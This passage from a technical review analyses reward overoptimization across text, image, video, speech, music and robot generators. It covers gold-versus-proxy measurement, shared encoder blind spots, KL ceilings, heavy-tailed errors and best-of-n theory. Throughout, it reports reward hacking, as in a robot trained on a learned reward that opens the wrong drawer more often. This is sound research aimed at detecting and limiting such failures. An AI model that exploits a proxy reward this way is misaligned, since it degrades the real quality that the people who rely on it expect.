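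Annotator agreement also depends on the form of the question. Five annotators in *SoliReward* (2025) agreed 54.67% of the time when they chose between two videos and 77.33% when they gave each video a yes/no label. Part of that difference may come from the number of possible answers, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose from 0.35 to 0.49.

For speech, different questions can even favour different generators. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic voices with actors. Listeners chose the synthetic voice in 19% of trials when asked which sounded more human, and in 36% when asked which they would rather talk to. The systems' rankings also differed between the two questions. A speech generator's gold reward could plausibly peak at a different distance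 depending on which question defines it.

### Reward models as the gold reward

A synthetic gold model is cheaper than human raters, but it needs to be clearly better than the proxies. For pictures, the preference model of Ban and colleagues is a candidate because its dataset is large. However, any model that sees a single picture will have trouble recognizing some failures, such as a drift toward photorealism. Ban and colleagues therefore added checks that compare each picture with the original generator's picture for the same prompt.

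The options for video look weaker. *IsoVRBench* tests nine reward models on pairs of videos in which one has a known fault. On the two tests that reuse frames, the median model chose correctly 39.8% and 47.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, while people scored 93% and 100%. If optimization pushed a video generator toward reusing frames, a typical model from this group would tend to score the change as an improvement.

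General AI models can do better, but their accuracy varies with the task. In *VideoGen-Agent* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the majority of three raters on 92% of 600 pairs. In *VBVR-Pro* (2026), a suite of visual reasoning tasks, the same model's agreement with individual votes was only 0.52, compared with 0.77 between people. These figures don't conflict, because the videos were different and a majority is easier to match than individual votes. But they do mean researchers should validate a gold model on the outputs they plan to measure.

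For speech, Girard and colleagues tested three automatic naturalness scores. Higher scores on two of them predicted lower human-likeness, and none of the three predicted which voice people would rather talk to. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports that three of five AI models that judge speech significantly preferred happy speech to neutral speech, although listeners were more evenly split. A generator trained against one of these three could learn to sound cheerful, and another judge with the same bias would score the change as an improvement.

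### Errors shared by the proxy and the gold model

In many reward models, a large pretrained network called an encoder turns a picture or sound into a list of numbers, and a smaller part turns those numbers into a score. If the encoder gives a flawed picture and a clean one almost the same numbers, any scoring part will give them almost the same score. Two reward models built on that encoder share this blind spot even if they were trained on very different preference data, so an optimizer that exploits it will raise both scores.

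A good fit can't show that the gold model is sound, because an error it shares with the proxy model can hide a decline without worsening the fit. Suppose true gold reward is d(1 − 0.25d), which peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, and the shared error adds 0.5d to the measured gold score. The measured curve is then d(1.5 − 0.25d), which still has the best-of-n form but peaks at d = 3, or 9 nats. At that point, true reward has fallen a quarter below its peak. In the RL formula, the same kind of error raises α and leaves the form unchanged.

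*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence of shared errors in language models. The team pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned every copy five times. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. The team then used one reward model to pick the best of n answers and scored its choices with the others. Models from the same pretraining run as the one that picked the answers gave them significantly higher scores than models from other runs did, and the gap didn't disappear at larger sizes.

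The same problem is likely with images. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that HPSv2 and PickScore both use a fine-tuned OpenCLIP-H encoder, and that a common aesthetic score uses a related CLIP model. PickScore is therefore not a very independent held-out metric for a generator trained on HPSv2. ImageReward, another preference score, uses a different encoder, BLIP. Even a different encoder may not be enough, since Hong and colleagues found no existing image reward that consistently penalized visible defects.

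Averaging several reward models reduces only the errors they don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with unbiased proxies, the expected gold reward from optimizing an ensemble approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of proxies. Models fine-tuned from the same base model may have correlated errors, which averaging more of them would not remove.

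Eisenstein and colleagues sensibly had an unrelated language model, PaLM 2, compare the answers as well, because their larger evaluation model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies. A second judge in another medium should likewise have a different encoder and, if possible, different preference data.

### Held-out metrics

A change in a held-out metric can be hard to interpret. Sometimes the selector and the evaluator are the same score. In an example from *Flash-BoN* (2026), ImageReward selected a picture with a banana for the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples", and that picture also had the highest ImageReward score.

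A metric other than the one being optimized may fall without any overoptimization. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) warns that selecting for CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, can reduce visual quality. If the metrics measure different things, a fall in one may be a trade-off that users would accept.

A metric can also rise as the outputs get worse. *GDRO* (2026) finds that, in generators trained on GenEval, which checks for requested objects, a separate score for matching the prompt rose with the amount of reward hacking. The paper therefore leaves that score out of its corrected measure for GenEval and keeps scores for coherence and style. In its text-rendering experiments, people mostly rated the methods as tied on text accuracy, even where the automatic text reader scored them differently.

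*TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied best-of-n to music with up to 32 draws and tracked three measures of how closely the selected clips resembled a reference collection. The three measures gave three different patterns as n grew, so using only one of them could have led to a different conclusion. Two of them used the same encoder, so the disagreement came partly from how they compared the collections. All three used encoders that are also part of the reward model.

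Simple physical measurements don't need an encoder. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) tracks brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness during optimization. These can reveal a drift that raises a learned score, though they don't measure whether a picture is good. Some damage is visible only across a whole set of outputs. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025), longer searches raised the quality of individual pictures but made the set less diverse. A gold score averaged over single pictures would not show that loss.

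### Confidence and the choice of what to rate

How well a reward model agrees with human raters depends on what the raters judge. In an early attempt to reduce overoptimization in image generators, Kim and colleagues (2024) generated 27,500 pictures from 550 prompts with Stable Diffusion v2.1, and three people labelled each picture as a good or bad match for its prompt. The team measured how often a reward model scored a good picture above a bad one, a statistic called AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. On prompts that asked for a certain number of objects, AUROC was 0.595 for CLIP, 0.657 for ImageReward and 0.731 for PickScore.

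The TextNorm method adjusts a reward for how confident the reward model seems. For the prompt "a photo of two dogs", it also scores the picture against similar but wrong prompts, such as "a photo of three dogs". It then scales the scores by a constant, exponentiates them, and divides the correct prompt's result by the sum of the results for all the prompts. With two wrong prompts, the new reward is 1/3 if all three scores are equal. If the correct prompt scores 2 and the wrong ones 0, with a scaling constant of 1, the new reward is 0.79.

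The full method, which also combined PickScore and ImageReward, raised AUROC on the counting prompts to 0.807. Averaged over all prompts, the confidence adjustment raised PickScore's AUROC from 0.764 to 0.780, and adding ImageReward raised it to 0.822, so the combination seems to have helped more than the adjustment. That fits the argument about shared errors, since the two models have different encoders.

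The team then fine-tuned generators and asked people to compare the results. With a supervised method, TextNorm won about twice as often as it lost on prompt matching, and image quality was similar or slightly better. With RL, prompt matching improved even more, but image quality got worse. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because the labels they used to tune TextNorm were mainly about prompt matching. If the gold reward had measured only prompt matching, the RL result would have looked like a success. The team evaluated selected checkpoints and did not plot results against KL, so the experiment can't test either formula.

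### When success and failure rise together

Robotics is a rare case where researchers can measure the outcome directly. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. The robot's controller is a denoising generator that produces movements instead of pictures. The proxy reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera frames whether the robot has succeeded, while the simulator recorded which drawer had opened.

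Over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%. The share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the team trained the same controller on the simulator's measure of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. This comparison shows that the proxy, not the training method, caused the extra failures. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after Robometer training.

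Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Its AUROC was 0.850 for separating successes from all failures, but only 0.539 for separating them from wrong-drawer failures. Most failed attempts achieved very little and were easy to recognize, which raised the overall figure. Wrong-drawer attempts averaged a score of 0.61, close to the 0.64 for successes and far above the overall average of 0.32.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the ideal solution to RL with a KL penalty, which multiplies the original probability of each attempt by exp(reward/penalty strength) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Under weak optimization, any outcome whose average reward is above the overall average becomes more common, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both replace attempts that did almost nothing. Under strong optimization, the outcome with the highest scores becomes the most common.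 If that outcome is a failure, the success rate eventually falls, producing the familiar peak. Luo and colleagues also saw this decline in two runs of a more restricted controller.

The team also used the explanation to correctly predict, from an untrained controller's attempts at a block-stacking task, which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised the share of wrong-block stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

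Whether gold reward had passed its peak in the drawer task depends on how it is defined. If only successes count, it was still rising. If the penalty for opening the wrong drawer equals the reward for opening the right one, the net change is −0.7 points, which is essentially no progress. A larger penalty would make it a clear decline. Image and video experiments have the same problem when a single gold score combines realism, prompt matching and visible defects, so they should also report each of these separately.

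### A minimum fair test

A convincing test in a new medium doesn't need to be enormous, but it does need several things that most experiments leave out.

1. The generator, prompts and optimizer stay fixed while only the proxy changes. The optimizer is best-of-n or policy-gradient RL.
2. One gold source labels the training data for every proxy. If the gold source is a model, it should have a different encoder from the proxies. Two proxies are enough to look for a common formula, while a claim about smooth coefficients needs several sizes and several amounts of data.
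3. The measurements extend well past the peak, ideally to twice the peak distance. For best-of-n this means using a deliberately weak proxy. To cover that range with 1,000 draws per prompt, gold reward has to peak at about 11 draws.
4. The researchers estimate KL in the same way throughout and check whether the error in the estimate changes with distance.
5. A control run optimizes the gold reward itself. If human ratings fall there too, the proxy's errors can't be the only cause.
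6. People compare outputs from the reference model, the apparent peak and the furthest point, without knowing which is which. They rate the main aspects of quality separately.
7. The researchers choose the formula and fit it on the early data before they collect the rest.

To separate the effect of the medium from that of the architecture, the experiment also needs at least one autoregressive and one denoising generator for the same medium, with the same prompts, proxies and gold reward. Kim, Lee and colleagues came close in their music experiments, which used one reward model to select outputs from two autoregressive and two denoising generators, but they had no independent gold reward to draw the curves.

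## Why true quality rises and then falls

A general inequality limits how far gold reward can rise for any generator, while its later fall depends on which outputs the reward model overrates. Nearly all of this theory comes from research on language models, but very little of it depends on text or tokens.

### A ceiling on the rise

Let Q be the reference model's distribution over finished outputs, P the optimized generator's distribution, and K the KL divergence KL(P‖Q). Let R be the gold reward and μ its average under Q. The gain is the average of R under P minus μ. The aim is to bound this gain using only K and the spread of R under Q.

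The derivation starts from the fact that KL is never negative. Take any function f of the output, multiply Q by e^f, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The KL divergence from P to this new distribution works out as K − E_P[f] + log E_Q[e^f], where E_P and E_Q are averages under P and Q. Since this can't be negative,

E_P[f] ≤ K + log E_Q[e^f].

This is the entropy inequality. Now choose f = t(R − μ) for some positive number t, and divide both sides by t:

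gain ≤ K/t + (1/t) · log E_Q[e^(t(R − μ))].

If R is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the logarithm equals t²σ²/2. A reward has Gaussian-like tails, or is "sub-Gaussian", if some constant σ keeps the logarithm at or below t²σ²/2 for every t. In that case

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where each term equals σ√(K/2). The result is

gain ≤ σ√(2K) = √2 · σd.

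To check the ceiling, suppose the muted, natural and vivid pictures from the earlier toy generator have gold scores of 0, 1 and 2. Optimization raises the average score from 0.5 to 1.3, a gain of 0.8, with a KL divergence of 0.585 nats. For a score with a limited range, half the range always works as σ. Here that is 1, so the ceiling is √(2 × 0.585) ≈ 1.08. Using the standard deviation of 0.67 instead would give a ceiling of 0.73, which is below the actual gain. So σ has to account for the tails, and the standard deviation can be too small when the scores are lopsided.

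The ceiling is also quite tight. The next table assumes Gaussian gold scores with σ = 1 and a perfect reward model, so best-of-n always keeps the output with the highest gold score.

| Draws | KL (nats) | Ceiling on the gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

With a perfect reward, best-of-n gets more than 90% of the possible gain. This explains why gold reward at first grows roughly in proportion to d. But the ceiling on the gain never falls, so it can't explain a peak. A generator's KL can also come from changes that don't affect quality or that reduce it. The same argument applied to −R shows that the loss can't exceed σ√(2K) either, provided the lower tail is also Gaussian-like.

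The fitted formulas must fail wherever they violate these limits. With the example coefficients used earlier (α = 0.6 and β = 0.25) and σ = 1, the RL formula exceeds the ceiling at distances below about 0.04. Both formulas also eventually fall faster than the limit on losses allows. For the best-of-n example, this happens at about 93 nats, far beyond what anyone could reach by sampling.

The derivation needs two distributions over outputs and a number for each output, so it works equally well for essays, songs and videos, whether the generator adds tokens or removes noise. If a researcher can compute only the path KL of a denoising generator, the ceiling still holds but is looser, since path KL is never smaller than output KL. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the ceiling depends only on the reward's tails under the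 reference model, so a better optimization algorithm can't raise it. The paper also extends the standard KL formula for best-of-n from finite sets of outputs to continuous ones such as pictures. In general the formula gives an upper limit on the KL, and ties between scores can make the true value lower.

### A limit set by the preference data

Aouad and colleagues add another limit, which depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the proxy. Their model has a large pool of possible outputs with independent Gaussian gold rewards. Each output is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and each comparison shows which of two outputs is better. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and reveal nothing about the others. Even a perfect learner can therefore do no better than choose the best relevant output among those 2M. Together with the KL ceiling, this gives

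gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

or roughly √min(log M, K).

They also show that comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) outputs comes close to this limit. This takes M comparisons and ranks the whole set. Since log √M is half of log M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large. The law keeps the same form if the label noise follows the Bradley–Terry model.

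In practice, the KL budget should grow like log(pM). If p = 1, a thousand comparisons support a budget of about 7.6 nats, and a million support about 14.5 nats.

To test the law, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold source and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. One generator, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated all the answers, with 600 for each of 1,000 training prompts and 8,192 for each of 128 test prompts. In each setting, the team trained proxies on ten amounts of data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. They then fitted straight lines to these peaks against different functions of M. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each fit explains, for four of the settings.

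| Proxy and labels | Optimizer | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Reweighting approximates the ideal solution to RL with a KL penalty, using only the sampled answers. When the labels were noisy, about a third of the comparisons differed from the exact ones.

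The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish less well between √log M and log M, because the two functions have nearly the same shape over this range. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the larger proxies with exact labels, but not for the smallest proxy. The fits don't test how gold reward changes with K. The team did not train the generator's weights or use human raters, and lists both as future work.

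The theory predicts a plateau where Gao and colleagues found a fall. In the proofs, the proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the comparisons, whereas real reward models are worse estimates. With the best possible estimate, the expected gold reward of the chosen output equals its expected proxy reward, so raising the proxy reward can't lower quality.

None of the theory's premises refer to text, but the assumption that gold rewards are independent is unrealistic in any medium. If they were independent, comparing two outputs would give no information about a third. A real reward model generalizes from its training examples to similar outputs, so it can learn much more from a small dataset. Generalizing also leads it to make errors on outputs unlike its training data.

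### Noise and unfamiliar outputs

Whether an inaccurate proxy makes true quality fall depends on how its error relates to the outputs that optimization favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy adds the same constant to every gold score, each score is wrong but the ranking is perfect, so best-of-n can't make quality worse.

Gao and colleagues interpret their two coefficients as two kinds of error. They link α to random noise in the proxy, an effect known as regressional Goodhart. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both Gaussian with average zero. An output with proxy score x then has an expected gold reward of

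x · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, an output with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold reward of 3. A higher proxy score is still better on average, so this kind of noise makes gold reward rise more slowly but can't make it fall.

Gao and colleagues link β to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy fails on outputs outside its training data. For example, a reward model might be trained only on cases where longer answers are better, and learn to always score longer answers higher. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the training data, where extra words have stopped helping. They expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the fall.

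A short calculation shows how these two effects can produce the best-of-n formula. Let s be the proxy score, with a standard normal distribution under the reference model. Suppose outputs with score s have an average gold reward of as − b(s² − 1). Noise lowers a, while b measures how much the relation bends down at high scores. Reweighting by e^(λs), the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty, shifts the whole distribution of scores up by λ and costs λ²/2 nats, so λ = √2 · d. The average gold reward becomes

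aλ − bλ² = d(√2 · a − 2bd),

which is the best-of-n formula with α = √2 · a and β = 2b. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, gold reward peaks at 8 nats. If b = 0, there is no peak.

This also helps explain why the two original formulas differ. In this example, ideal RL gives a parabola, but PPO gave a curve with a logarithm. PPO was probably far from the ideal solution, which would fit with how much KL it used.

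In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) give the best direct evidence that unfamiliar outputs cause the fall. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's prediction error on a new answer measured how unfamiliar that answer was, and they subtracted a multiple of this error from the reward. The generator was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the gold reward was whether the answer was correct.

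On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ordinary best-of-n reached 79.3% accuracy, then fell 7.7 points by 512 draws. With the penalty, it reached 82.6% and fell only 1.5 points. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the penalty reduced the fall from 15.6 points to 7.5, even though the predictor had trained only on maths answers. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network made the penalty much less effective, which suggests that unfamiliarity to the reward model is what matters.

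The experiment doesn't prove that unfamiliarity caused the whole fall. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model was even more accurate than combining familiarity with reward, at 22.1% against 11.0% with 512 draws. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from relying less on a poor reward model. The method treats each answer as a whole instead of a string of tokens, so researchers could try it on any reward model with internal features, including one for pictures.

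*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) separates the gain from the error more formally. It studies soft best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring output but not always the top one. The paper's bound has one term that grows with the strength of selection, much like the square-root ceiling, and another for the difference between the proxy and gold rewards. Stronger selection always improves the bound if the proxy is perfect, but an intermediate strength is best when it isn't.

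### Heavy-tailed errors

The square-root ceiling holds only if the tails shrink quickly. A proxy's errors can instead have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a Gaussian. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a generator can then reach any proxy reward, however high, while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model.

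For example, suppose a proxy score exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. Raising their share to 1% adds about 15 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. Scores above a million are far rarer, but raising their share to one in 100,000 adds the same 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Nearly all outputs stay the same, so if the gold reward has light tails, its average hardly changes and doesn't fall below its starting level. Optimization can therefore raise the proxy reward indefinitely without improving quality, and a KL penalty can't prevent this.

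Light-tailed errors have the opposite effect if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that gold reward then grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, as long as gold reward has light tails and no maximum.

The proof for heavy tails assumes that each choice the generator makes leads to exactly one next state, as adding a token does, and that the reward depends only on the finished output. A denoising generator meets both conditions if each choice is the next, slightly cleaner picture. According to the paper, the proof also covers continuous choices. A score with a fixed maximum can't have heavy tails in this sense, so a yes/no check on a picture is safe from this particular failure.

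Heavy-tailed reward errors probably don't explain why true quality falls in language models. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A model that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. But they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but not certain.

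If the errors have light tails but gold reward still falls, the errors are probably not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that outputs with large errors have features that people dislike. They also leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes a classification based on tails. Optimization stays useful when gold reward has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets relatively heavier. Tail weight isn't enough to predict the outcome, though, because the link between error and quality also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the assumption that the two are independent. In one of its examples, gold reward declines toward zero and does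 so faster when the error's tail is lighter, which is the reverse of what the tails alone would suggest.

### When the highest scores belong to bad outputs

For best-of-n, this link determines the whole curve. Let u be an output's proxy rank, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let g(u) be the average gold reward of outputs at that rank. If scores have no ties, the winner of n draws has rank u with probability density n · u^(n−1). The average gold reward is therefore

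∫ g(u) · n · u^(n−1) du,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. As n grows, the top ranks count for more. Gold reward falls when the very top ranks contain worse outputs than the ranks just below them.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible curves: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and a steady fall. Their theorem rules out any other shape for every bounded gold reward, which is too general. Suppose outputs are good if their proxy score is between the 60th and 95th percentiles or in the top one in 10,000, and bad otherwise. The chance that best-of-n chooses a good output is 35% with one draw, 70% with five, under 2% with 100, and almost 100% with a million, so the curve has two turning points. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if g(u), the average gold reward at proxy percentile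 u, has at most one turning point, which is plausible for many reward models but isn't guaranteed.

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to predict when true quality falls on problems with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. For Gaussian scores, the highest of m draws is approximately mean + standard deviation × √(2 log m), so the mean matters most when there are few draws, but the standard deviation matters more as m grows.

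Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if correct answers have the higher mean score but incorrect answers have the larger spread. The two maximums are about equal at

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are means and standard deviations, c stands for correct and w for wrong. This gives the rough scale of the turning point, not its exact position.

The value of n* can differ enormously between reward models. The team had several of them score the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The average means and variances give an n* of about 4 draws for the reward model RAMO and tens of thousands for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. These figures are only illustrative, because n* varies from problem to problem and changes a lot with small changes in the averages. Still, the generator and problems were identical, so only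 the reward model can explain the difference.

Both conditions for a rise and fall held in 71% of the cases the team examined. But the fall often comes too late to matter, or affects too few problems to lower the average. With the same Skywork model, accuracy over all problems rose from 33.5% at 32 draws to 39.5% at 8,192, but accuracy on the problems where the team identified reward hacking fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. An average curve that keeps rising can therefore hide severe overoptimization on some prompts.

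The theory assumes independent draws and continuous scores, and neither assumption requires the samples to be text. A researcher could apply the theory to images by replacing correct and incorrect answers with clean and defective pictures, although most pictures don't divide neatly into two groups.

### Scores that are not Gaussian

Several of these calculations assume Gaussian scores, but real scores often aren't Gaussian. Aouad and colleagues found that the gold scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness from −0.75 to −0.22 (a Gaussian has zero skewness). Yano and colleagues ran a standard test of fit on the proxy scores of a Pythia model's answers to MATH problems. For incorrect answers, a Gaussian passed the test on 45% of problems with one Skywork reward model, but on only 9% with another and 5% with RAMO. Distributions that allow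 some skew usually passed more often.

This objection barely weakens the square-root ceiling, which requires only that the tails shrink at least as fast as a Gaussian's for some σ. Any score with a fixed range meets this condition, and a longer lower tail doesn't make large gains easier. If the upper tail is somewhat fatter than a Gaussian's, the ceiling gains an extra term proportional to K. Using the ordinary standard deviation as σ could still give the wrong height for the ceiling, as in the toy example.

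It is a much bigger problem for predicting the fall, because the turning point n* depends exponentially on the difference between two standard deviations, and calculating it requires assuming that the Gaussian shape continues far into the upper tail, where there are few samples to check it. Yano and colleagues turned their formula into a rule for when to stop sampling. On the problems where the Skywork model led to reward hacking, the rule raised accuracy at a budget of 8,192 draws from 4.9% to 8.6%, which recovers only about a third of the accuracy lost between 32 and 8,192 draws.

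### What should carry over to other generators

The square-root ceiling should apply to every generator in this comparison, though its height will vary. If an image generator's pictures for a prompt are so similar that σ is half that of a more varied generator, it needs four times the KL to reach the same ceiling. This changes the scale of the curve but gives no reason to expect denoising to change its shape.

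The peak and the fall should vary much more, because they depend on how the reward model scores the outputs that optimization finds. A reward model trained on one generator's pictures may be reliable for that generator but fail early on another's, even if both work by denoising. The optimization method also matters, since reward-gradient training can make pictures look unnatural.

A researcher can predict the best-of-n curve without assuming a formula by drawing one large pool of outputs from the reference model, scoring each with both the proxy and the gold reward, and estimating g(u) from those scores. This gives the expected gold reward at every n up to about the size of the pool, and it works as easily for music as for text. RL has no equivalent shortcut, because training can reach outputs that would almost never appear in the pool.

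None of these theories derives the smooth decline in β that Gao and colleagues measured as their proxy reward models grew larger. It is reasonable to guess that larger image or audio reward models would also be more robust, but experiments are needed to find how quickly robustness improves with size.

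## Measuring KL divergence when a generator works in many steps

The fitted formulas and the square-root ceiling both use the output KL, the KL divergence between the distributions of finished outputs. This takes little extra work to compute for an autoregressive generator. For a denoising generator, usually only the path KL can be computed, which is larger than the output KL by an amount that depends partly on sampler settings unrelated to the reward.

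Since a text's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so is the output KL. With p for the optimized generator and q for the reference model,

output KL = Σ E_p[KL(p(next token | earlier tokens) ‖ q(next token | earlier tokens))],

where the sum runs over the positions in the text. Each term compares two lists of next-token probabilities. As Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, point out, a single pass through the network gives the log probabilities of all the tokens in a text, so measuring KL takes one pass through each model. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 6 nats over a 300-token answer, about the same as best-of-n with 1,000 draws.

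This works equally well for generators that produce image or audio tokens. A decoder then turns the tokens into pixels or sound. Decoding can't increase the KL, and it leaves the KL unchanged if different token sequences always give different outputs.

A denoising generator with random steps has no such formula, because the density of a finished picture has no closed form. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, therefore call the output KL intractable for diffusion models. The density of each step is still available, and the usual substitute for the output KL is calculated from these step densities.

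### Why the sum over steps is an upper bound

The density of a whole denoising sequence is the density of the starting noise times the density of each step. Both generators start from the same noise, so that factor cancels when one density is divided by the other. Taking logarithms and averaging over sequences from the optimized generator leaves

path KL = Σ E_p[KL(p(next picture | current picture) ‖ q(next picture | current picture))],

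where the sum now runs over the denoising steps. If a step is Gaussian with variance s² under both models, its KL is the squared difference between the two means divided by 2s².

The density of the sequence is also the density of the finished picture times the density of the earlier, noisier pictures given the finished one. Splitting it this way gives

path KL = output KL + E_p[KL(p(earlier pictures | output) ‖ q(earlier pictures | output))].

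The last term measures how differently the two generators arrive at the same picture. It can't be negative, so the path KL is never smaller than the output KL. Fan and colleagues stated this bound as a lemma in the 2023 DPOK paper and used the path KL as their training penalty, although they wanted the KL of the final image alone. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) describes this substitution as current practice.

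An autoregressive generator has no such gap, because a finished text contains all of its earlier stages. Only one sequence of stages could have led to it, so the last term is zero.

### A Gaussian example

The gap can be very large even for a simple generator. Suppose the output is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1. A share v of this variance comes from noise added during the steps, and the rest comes from the starting noise. Training shifts the average output by 1 and leaves the variance unchanged, so the output KL is 1²/2 = 0.5 nats.

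If the shift is spread evenly over T steps, each step moves the mean by 1/T and has a variance of v/T. The KL of one step is (1/T)²/(2v/T) = 1/(2vT), so the T steps sum to a path KL of 1/(2v).

| Share of variance added during the steps, v | Output KL (nats) | Path KL (nats) | Distance d from path KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 7.07 |

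The three generators differ only in their samplers, and their outputs match one another exactly both before and after training. Yet someone who fitted the best-of-n formula against path KL would get a β ten times smaller at v = 0.1 than at v = 1, and might conclude that the generator with v = 1 was far more prone to overoptimization. Coefficients from different samplers therefore can't be compared directly.

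The formula can still hold. If training shifts the mean by m instead of 1, the output KL is m²/2 and the path KL is m²/(2v), so the ratio of path KL to output KL is 1/v throughout training. A constant ratio only rescales the horizontal axis. But the ratio is constant here because the shift is always spread evenly across the steps. With v = 1 and ten equal steps, making a shift of 1 entirely in one step gives a path KL of 5 nats instead of 0.5. If training first changes many steps a little and later concentrates its changes in a few, the ratio will not stay constant.

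Penalty strengths have the same problem. Suppose the reward is the output itself, and training subtracts λ times the KL. The best shift is 1/λ if the penalty uses the output KL, but v/λ if it uses the path KL. At v = 0.1, the best shift under the path KL is a tenth of that under the output KL for the same λ.

### How steady is the ratio in practice?

The gap disappears in one case. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) studies a sampler that adds enough noise along the way to make the output independent of the starting noise, like v = 1 in the example. The paper shows that the ideal solution to RL with a KL penalty changes the probability of each finished picture, but not the distribution of noisy pictures leading to it. The conditional term is then zero, and the path KL equals the output KL.

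Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution exactly. In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities for flow models trained with the same kind of sampler, using small artificial datasets for which the output density takes little compute to calculate. The table shows the results for one dataset, eight clusters of points in a plane, as the optimization gets stronger.

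| Optimization strength | Path KL (nats) | Output KL (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.38 | 3.33 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 1.3 |

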